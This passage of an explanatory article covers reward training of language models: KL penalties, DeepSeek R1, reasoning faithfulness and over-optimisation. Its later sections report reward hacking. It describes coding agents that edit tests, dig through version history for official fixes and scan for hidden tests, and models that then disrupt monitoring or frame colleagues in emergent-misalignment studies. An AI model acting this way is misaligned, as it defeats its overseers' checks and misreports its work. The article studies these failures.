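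Discarding the wrong samples and keeping the rest gives exactly that proportion. Each on-policy update therefore pulls the model towards the nearest version of itself that is always right. Training on target texts can pull it in any direction, however far. For example, if another model wrote a solution that the model being trained gives a probability of one in a million, learning to write only that solution means a divergence of 13.8 nats from the original model.

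Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training ends at the nearest solution, under assumptions that neural networks don't strictly meet. Ordinary gradient steps also favour the more common answer. In the example, they would end with a divergence between 1.20 and 1.61, still well below 2.30.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most of their tests, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting. However, models fine-tuned on correct samples from the starting model still forgot more than the reward-trained ones, which fits the theory poorly because those samples should be the nearest possible targets. Repeated training on a fixed set probably teaches a model those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new samples at the start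 of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

Training on text from a similar model seems to do less damage than training on text from a dissimilar one. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Gemma model on solutions by a larger Qwen model, and Gemma's performance declined much more broadly. The supervised Qwen model beat the reward-trained models on GPQA Diamond, a science test outside its training data.

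How far a model moves during training does not fully explain how much it forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a reward-trained model that kept more of its old skill than a supervised one, although its outputs had moved further. Limiting how far a model moves is not enough either. When Lin and colleagues penalised supervised fine-tuning for moving the parameters, Llama's success with arbitrary new Sokoban commands rose from 0% to 67%, but its success with the original ones fell from 92% to 77%.

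### Why a reward model should add nothing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that learning from its own samples in itself improves a model's performance on the trained task. They studied training on human preference comparisons, where developers can either train a reward model first or train the policy on the comparisons directly, as DPO does.

Training a reward model first, rather than training the policy directly on the comparisons, seems pointless. All of the reward model's information comes from those comparisons, and processing data can't add information to it. Scoring new samples from the policy doesn't add any new human preferences.

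The mathematics supports this suspicion. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the policy that maximises a reward r is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}$$

Taking logarithms for two outputs and subtracting gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the reward difference on the left, so DPO substitutes the right-hand side and fits the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. For example, a policy that has multiplied the odds of the first output against the second by 2.7 implies the same labeler preferences as a reward difference of 1. If reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences, DPO and training against a fitted reward model have the same best policy.

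### Why it helps anyway

Swamy and colleagues found that a model learned to summarise Reddit posts better from its own samples (on-policy) than directly from a fixed set of comparisons (offline). They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and gave both methods the same starting model, comparisons, number of updates and training algorithm (DPO). The on-policy version sampled 25 summaries per post and learned from the two that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with fewer comparisons.

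They considered five explanations and found a problem with each, while allowing that several may contribute.

| Proposed explanation | Problem |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| On-policy training stays closer to the reference model | The gap remained when both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
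| Reward models make better use of varied data | On-policy training still helped when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar outputs better | They also judge familiar ones better, which still needs explaining |

They favour the explanation that checking is simpler to learn than generating. In a maze, for example, a grader only has to check that a route reaches the goal without passing through walls, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn the grader but not the policy. On-policy training can then search for outputs that the grader scores highly, whereas DPO has to learn the policy directly from the same comparisons.

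If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be able to check summaries well. One much smaller than the policy did pick the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. The advantage of on-policy training should also disappear when generating is as easy as checking. It shrank to about one point for two-word summaries, and it vanished when the score was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Generating is as easy as checking under ROUGE-L because anyone who knows the human-written summary well enough to compute the score could copy it out.

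The two-word result is the more convincing, although such short summaries leave little room for any method to do better. The ROUGE-L result is weaker because a reward model that can't see the reference for a new post will be a poor grader, and almost any theory would then predict no gain. The explanation also implies that the gap should close with enough comparisons, but the dataset was too small to show this. This explanation is the best supported of the six, but the evidence comes from one main task and one family of models.

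The benefit of learning from its own samples is less puzzling when a model's outputs can be checked automatically. AlphaProof, for instance, had no example proofs for most of its training problems, so likelihood training on the same data was not an option.

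## What still ties a reward-trained model to human writing?

A model can learn from its own samples without any human example of the task, but it has already learned to predict trillions of tokens of mostly human text. That starting point determines which outputs it samples, and so which ones a grader can reinforce. Many developers have also deliberately kept the model close to its starting point by penalizing KL divergence from the reference model.

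### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the penalty, the objective J(π) is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy, which the derivation of DPO used for β = 1, takes each output's reference probability, multiplies it by e^{r/β}, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

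*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

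The table applies the formula to the 17 × 6 example, where A and B earn a reward of 1 and the other outputs earn 0.

| | A: "102" | B: "100 + 2 = 102" | C: "112" | D: "I don't know" | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | >0.99 |

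At every β, correct answers become more likely, but A stays twice as likely as B. Both earn the same reward, so the ratio between them still comes from the reference model, which learned it from its training text. The same is true of language, tone, layout and anything else the grader doesn't score.

The divergence penalty lowers accuracy. At β = 0.5, the model that scores highest on the objective, at 0.54, still gets the answer wrong 24% of the time. A model that is always right, with A and B in the same proportion, scores only 0.40, because its divergence of 1.20 nats incurs a penalty of 0.60.

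### Reward training as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, e^{r/β} as the evidence, and training as a way to approximate the posterior. In the example, the odds of a correct answer start at 3 to 7. With β = 0.5, the evidence favours correct answers by a factor of 7.4, which raises the odds to 3.2 to 1, or 76%. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as close to absolute truth, while a strong one allows only a modest update.

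On this view, a developer decides separately which distribution to aim for and how to reach it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference model's distribution with every output that contains swearing removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The developer could train the model to approximate that target, or leave the model as it is and discard any sample that contains a swear word.

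Korbak and colleagues contrast this with maximising the reward alone. If one output scores higher than all others, the best policy always produces that output, which they call *distribution collapse*. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which models trained on a reward became less fluent or less varied. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty, rather than reward maximisation, explains the success of training on human preferences, because other methods that minimise a divergence work well without reinforcement learning.

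That conclusion is weaker now that developers train strong reasoning models with no penalty. It also applied only to the ideal end point of training. Korbak and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't explain how reward grows with KL divergence during real training and gives little guidance on settings such as β.

The penalty also preserves less variety in practice than it should in theory. Yue and colleagues found that adding one made a model's pass@128 much worse. This may be because the divergence from the ideal policy π\* is measured in the direction that averages over the model's own samples. For β = 0.5, a model that only writes A is just 0.68 nats from π\*, even though it has lost B. Measured in the other direction, which averages over the ideal policy's outputs, the divergence would be infinite. A model that has stopped writing B also gets no samples of B from which to relearn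 it.

### Why the penalty has shrunk

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2% per update to keep the divergence near that target. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes how developers later switched to a small constant β and then dropped it for many reasoning models.

One reason is that the penalty partly protected against a flawed reward model, and answer checkers are harder to exploit. Another is that reasoning models train for so long that a fixed reference model hinders them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1, gives a β of 0.001. With that setting, a gain of 1 in reward offsets a divergence of 1,000 nats. By comparison, a model that learned to write only one text, which originally had a one-in-a-million chance, would diverge by 13.8 nats. The developers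 also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so for most of that time the penalty tied it to a recent version of itself.

How a developer applies the penalty also matters. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. A longer answer then accumulates a larger penalty, which may discourage the long reasoning the developers wanted.

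Developers are dropping the penalty entirely when they train agents. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward of its terminal agent, so it set β to zero in the final recipe. In the team's runs, training collapsed more often beyond ten turns of interaction and did not collapse below five. Newer methods such as DPPO instead limit how far the model drifts from the copy that generates its samples, which helps keep training stable but does not keep the model close to human text.

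### Removing the human demonstrations

Without a penalty, the pretrained starting point still ties the model to human writing, as does the tendency of on-policy training to settle on nearby solutions. R1-Zero is the best-known test of how far a model can go from that starting point without demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human solutions would limit what the model explored, partly because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on or check their work.

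The model received a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither part depended on what the reasoning contained. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 samples per question.

R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several samples. The average human competitor scores about 38%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.90. Its answers grew much longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often, although part of that increase must come from the extra length.

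*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the model's role when they attribute its longer reasoning to its own adaptation, without external changes. The word "wait" also became much more common after about step 8,000, so the higher limit may have contributed to the "aha moment" that made the model famous.

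R1-Zero still relied on human writing. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the supplement describes as web pages and e-books containing a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Some pages also included answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the supplement, this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for the reward to select from. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong pretrained model can do without demonstrations at the next stage of training, which is a narrower result than learning to reason from a reward alone.

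### What R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. The model was also poor at writing and general questions, which its reward had not covered. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems in four stages:

1. **A readable start.** R1-Zero generated solutions to thousands of problems, and a filter kept those that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3-Base then trained on them as target texts.
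2. **Reward training with a language reward.** The model earned extra reward for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. **More supervised fine-tuning.** This used about 600,000 reasoning samples, screened for mixed languages and long paragraphs, and 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation.
4. **Reward training on mixed tasks.** Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness joined the automatic checks.

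The table shows scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's replies to general requests with another model's, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
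| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

A few thousand readable examples greatly improved instruction following. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but lower on graduate-level science and nine points lower on the olympiad. R1 was trained for about 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, and its first round of reward training capped answer length at half of R1-Zero's final limit. Either difference could explain the lower scores, so we can't conclude from them that making a model reason like a person weakens it.

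DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the readable examples. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores hardly changed, and coding scores fell slightly. So a readable start wasn't enough to keep the reasoning in one language, and DeepSeek also had to measure and reward consistency throughout training.

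### Reasoning that no longer matters

Text in a single language can still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. The supplement warns that R1's first-person style, which DeepSeek chose because users liked it, may win trust that the model hasn't earned. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, devised two measures of what the written reasoning contributes:

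- *Causal importance* is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means that the model would have given the same answer anyway.
- *Sufficiency* is whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. After deleting the answer from the text, they gave the reasoning to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts produce the same answer.

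Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. In the most extreme cases, the reasoning almost disappeared. A Llama model trained on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

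The likely cause is that many of these puzzles don't require written reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, models trained to answer directly did about as well as those trained to reason first. Where either measure stayed high, the models trained to reason first were 18 points more accurate. On the hardest MATH problems, reward training raised the model's accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, its causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

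Reward training thus tends to keep written reasoning when the model needs it to earn the reward. This is somewhat reassuring for hard problems, where people have the most reason to read it. But reasoning that helps the model isn't necessarily readable to people, as R1-Zero showed. The percentages also come from models with at most 7 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so they are weak evidence about today's leading models.

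Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For eight of the worst puzzles, they first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. Sufficiency after reward training was about 0.65 with 64 of these examples and less than 0.1 with none, and accuracy improved too. The second remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward. This improved both measures and left accuracy about the same, but the vocabulary of the reasoning became poorer.

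### Variety and length

Variety can shrink even when the grader makes no mistakes. In the 17 × 6 example, each update on expected reward widens A's lead over B. If training uses very small steps and no penalty, A has a probability of 0.87 and B has 0.08 when the pass rate reaches 0.95. A started out twice as likely as B and is now 11 times as likely, even though the grader never preferred A to B. The entropy of the model's choice, a common measure of variety, has fallen from 1.09 to 0.51 nats.

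Some of that loss comes from the wrong answers going away. If A and B had kept their original proportion, the entropy at the same pass rate would be about 0.82 nats. The rest is a loss of correct alternatives, which matters to anyone who wants several drafts of a story or several approaches to a hard problem. Real models share parameters between prompts, so the size of the effect won't carry over to them, but Yue and colleagues measured the narrowing that this example would lead us to expect.

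Training on a reward can make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. R1-Zero's reasoning grew because longer reasoning solved more problems, while some of Yu and colleagues' models stopped reasoning because it didn't help them solve more. People adjust the length of an explanation to the reader, but neither reward depended on whether the length suited a reader. Even after the fixes made to it, R1 still wrote too much on simple questions.

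### Is human text a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, see the tie to human writing mainly as a limit to overcome. They argue that a model that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. They say the same of a model whose reward comes from experts judging actions in advance, because the experts will mark down good ideas they don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of actions, such as students' exam results for a tutor or measured strength for a new material.

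They extend the argument to reasoning. Human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and a model that imitates human reasoning also copies its errors. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and only testing ideas against the world would have corrected it. Their main example is AlphaProof, which was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving a system existing human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question for AI, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself.

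The argument is strong where exact checking is possible. AlphaProof's reasoning need not resemble a person's, because Lean verifies every step, and models have since proved results that no person had proved. The argument is weaker as a case against human language. R1 reasons in a more human style than R1-Zero and still matches it on a hard mathematics competition. When no program can check the steps, people have to read them, which they couldn't do if the model used a more efficient private notation.

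The opposite reading is that human text carries norms that no one thought to put in the reward, such as keeping to one language, explaining a step, or stopping when the question is answered. The evidence is more direct here, because researchers saw several of these properties decay during training and restored them with small amounts of text or an extra reward. The two readings mostly concern different things. Human writing habits are a large part of what makes a model's work usable, even though human solutions may well limit what it can achieve.

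People still guide the reward in Silver and Sutton's proposal. A user states a goal such as getting fitter, a neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction corrects that reward over time. But users can give feedback only on what they see. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, its reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. If the reasoning got worse but the summary didn't, that reward would not change.

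## What happens when the score and the intended task come apart?

OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

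OpenAI had assumed that a high score meant a good race. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for progress toward a goal. In this case it changed the best strategy, because circling scored higher than finishing. OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations or human feedback instead. Language model developers later used both, but a model trained on human feedback could also score well without doing the intended task.

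### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent that is asked to repair a function and rewarded when the tests pass could make them pass without repairing the function.

| What happens | Reward | Intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the agent's repair is wrong and the tests catch it | low | not done |
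| Misread instruction: the agent correctly repairs a different function | usually low | not done |
| Reward hacking: the agent changes the tests so that anything passes | high | not done |
| Over-optimisation: over many updates, the average reward rises while the average repair gets worse | rising | done less and less well |

A wrong repair that passes a weak test is a borderline case of reward hacking. In a single sample, it is a mistake that the grader missed. If training then makes such repairs more common because they pass, the model has learned to hack, regardless of what it knows or intends.

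Over-optimisation is a trend across a whole training run. Reward hacking can cause it, but it can also happen when a reader wouldn't call any single output a cheat. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

Some researchers prefer a narrower definition. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines hacking as what happens when pursuing a reward that works within some range of behaviour makes a system worse at the true objective outside that range. This definition might not cover an agent that used to fail a problem honestly and now fails it by editing the tests, because the agent has not become worse at the problem. The broader definition covers this case and fits how most papers on coding agents use the term.

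### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be trained to raise a reward model's score before quality suffers. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" grader. They used it to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's score, and compared that score with the gold grader's.

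The small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, following the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. α reflects how much the model gains early on, and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Measured against that peak, the curve has the same shape for any α and β:

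| KL divergence, relative to the best value | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% | −48% |

Stopping at half the ideal divergence therefore gives up very little of the possible improvement, while going far past the ideal erases all of it. In practice, a developer can't tell when true performance peaks, because only the small reward model's score is available during training.

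Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Outputs that score 3 points above the mean are then, on average, 1.5 points above the mean in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means better quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops improving the answers.

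They also tried a KL penalty. It made training settle at a smaller divergence but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

The experiment can't capture errors in the gold grader, which was only a model of what labelers prefer. Gao and colleagues also expected that the curve might not hold for models able to manipulate a grader deliberately, which their models could not do.

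### What later work changed

The same curve appeared in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality are better established than the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

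$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

People can identify good outputs only among those they have compared, and the best of M normally distributed values grows roughly as the square root of log M. Allowing more divergence than log M brings no further improvement and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. A straight line in the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.0%, while growth in proportion to that number explained only 57%. So the returns to more data clearly diminish, though the exact form remains uncertain. The formula predicts that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. These tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model. They did not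 involve training a policy, which Gao and colleagues had found to behave differently.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for some kinds of error in the reward, even a strong KL penalty does not make training on it safe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution:

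$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A model could raise its average reward by 10 points through reward errors alone if 1% of its outputs had errors of about 1,000 points. The table gives the KL divergence this takes when the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ˣ (not heavy-tailed).

| Size of the error | How often the model produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
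|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the errors have a heavy tail, the required divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger. The model can therefore get any amount of reward while staying almost identical to the reference model, and its outputs are on average no better than before. When the errors have an exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats, so the penalty on divergence still limits the model to some extent.

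The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. They tested the smaller one only on random strings of tokens, where its scores looked light-tailed. The larger one's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that the larger model scores highly found little to exploit. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and require more than 13 nats of KL divergence. Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues saw, although OpenAI's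 reward models may have been different. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that a reward model's errors are related to quality, so that the outputs it overrates most tend to be bad.

A pass-or-fail reward can't have a heavy tail because it never exceeds 1, but a KL penalty may still offer little protection against reward hacking. If the reference model hacks in one sample out of a thousand, a model that always hacks has a divergence from it of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With DeepSeek-R1's KL coefficient (β) of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.007, while the hack receives a reward of 1.

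*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links a reward model's accuracy to how flat the reward is around the solution that training finds. It proposes a different constraint, which steers updates towards flatter regions, where the reward is more likely to be accurate.

### Training, selection and prompting

Optimising a flawed score causes problems even when the model's parameters don't change. A developer can sample many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n*, or revise the model's standing instructions until the score improves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these methods with training by exactly working out a small example with five possible outputs and two graders, each with a different flaw.

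| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Grader A overrates two rare outputs, while grader B overrates the most common one. Wahi represents training with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and prompting with a family of distributions that can shift in only one direction and by a limited amount. Average true quality starts at 0.31.

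| Method | Grader A, best point | Grader A, strongest optimisation | Grader B, strongest optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With grader A, training and best-of-n reproduce the rise and fall in output quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Prompting avoids most of the fall because it can't concentrate on the rare, overrated outputs. With grader B, every method makes the outputs worse from the start. Prompting's inability to concentrate on rare outputs doesn't help here, because the overrated output is already the most common one.

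The example is too small to rank the methods for real systems, and its "prompt" is only a formula. It does show that safety depends on where the grader makes errors, so staying close to the starting model is not safe in itself.

Wahi also recalls a case from a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate a judge gave for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. A person can at least read what changed in a prompt, which is much harder with parameters. When the methods are combined, a prompt can make an exploit more common, best-of-n can select it, and training on the selected outputs can then make it permanent.

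### How often current models hack

Developers report reward hacking in their own models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite six system cards as evidence, from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. They add that hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and have led to real-world incidents, including one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

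In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading coding models in November 2026 on problems they had not seen before. The environment contained no copy of the answer, so a model could succeed only by solving the problem. Nearly every model still looked for one. They searched the project's history for the official fix, examined its version-control system's stored files, and scanned the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code.

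The environment prevented these hacking attempts from succeeding. The models differed in how often they tried to hack and how far they went, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The rate therefore depends heavily on problem difficulty, and no single percentage describes how often current models hack.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, since searching for the answer earns reward only if the answer is sometimes there. But tests of finished models can't show where the models learned to do this. They may also have learned it from text about software development, which describes how to look through a project's history, often a legitimate thing to do.

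Another way to measure hacking is to set tasks that can't be solved legitimately. ImpossibleBench changes the tests in existing coding problems so that they contradict the instructions. Any code that passes is then a hack, or at least was written specially to satisfy the tests. This makes hacks easy to count, though in a situation that developers try to avoid. Reading a model's reasoning is less reliable, because it can look plausible while the model exploits a loophole, as Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn. They propose detecting hacks from the model's internal computations instead.

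### Whether hacking spreads to other conduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests might learn only that, or it might also become less trustworthy in general, which would make reward hacking a safety problem as well as a nuisance. In 2024, Anthropic showed that models could learn to hack their own reward system after training in simpler settings.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their models learned to hack coding environments from the company's real training runs and then misbehaved on unrelated tests, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Outsiders could not access the environments or the models' parameters, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and environments, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

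They used four models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion. The training problems came from programming contests, without the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily solve. The environment allowed three hacks, such as ending the program before the tests could check anything. Following Anthropic's design, the models learned about the hacks in one of two ways:

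- **From the prompt.** The instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them.
- **From documents.** Before reward training, the model trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention them.

In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most KL penalty settings, despite being asked not to. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. The table shows how often some of the models misbehaved afterwards. The overall rate averages six tests, including two that checked whether a model would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague.

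| Model | Source of the hacks | Overall | Disrupts monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

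In the most misaligned run in the table, the colleague test accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The model's behaviour was alarming on that test but fairly ordinary on the others, which is a narrower result than a general shift towards bad behaviour.

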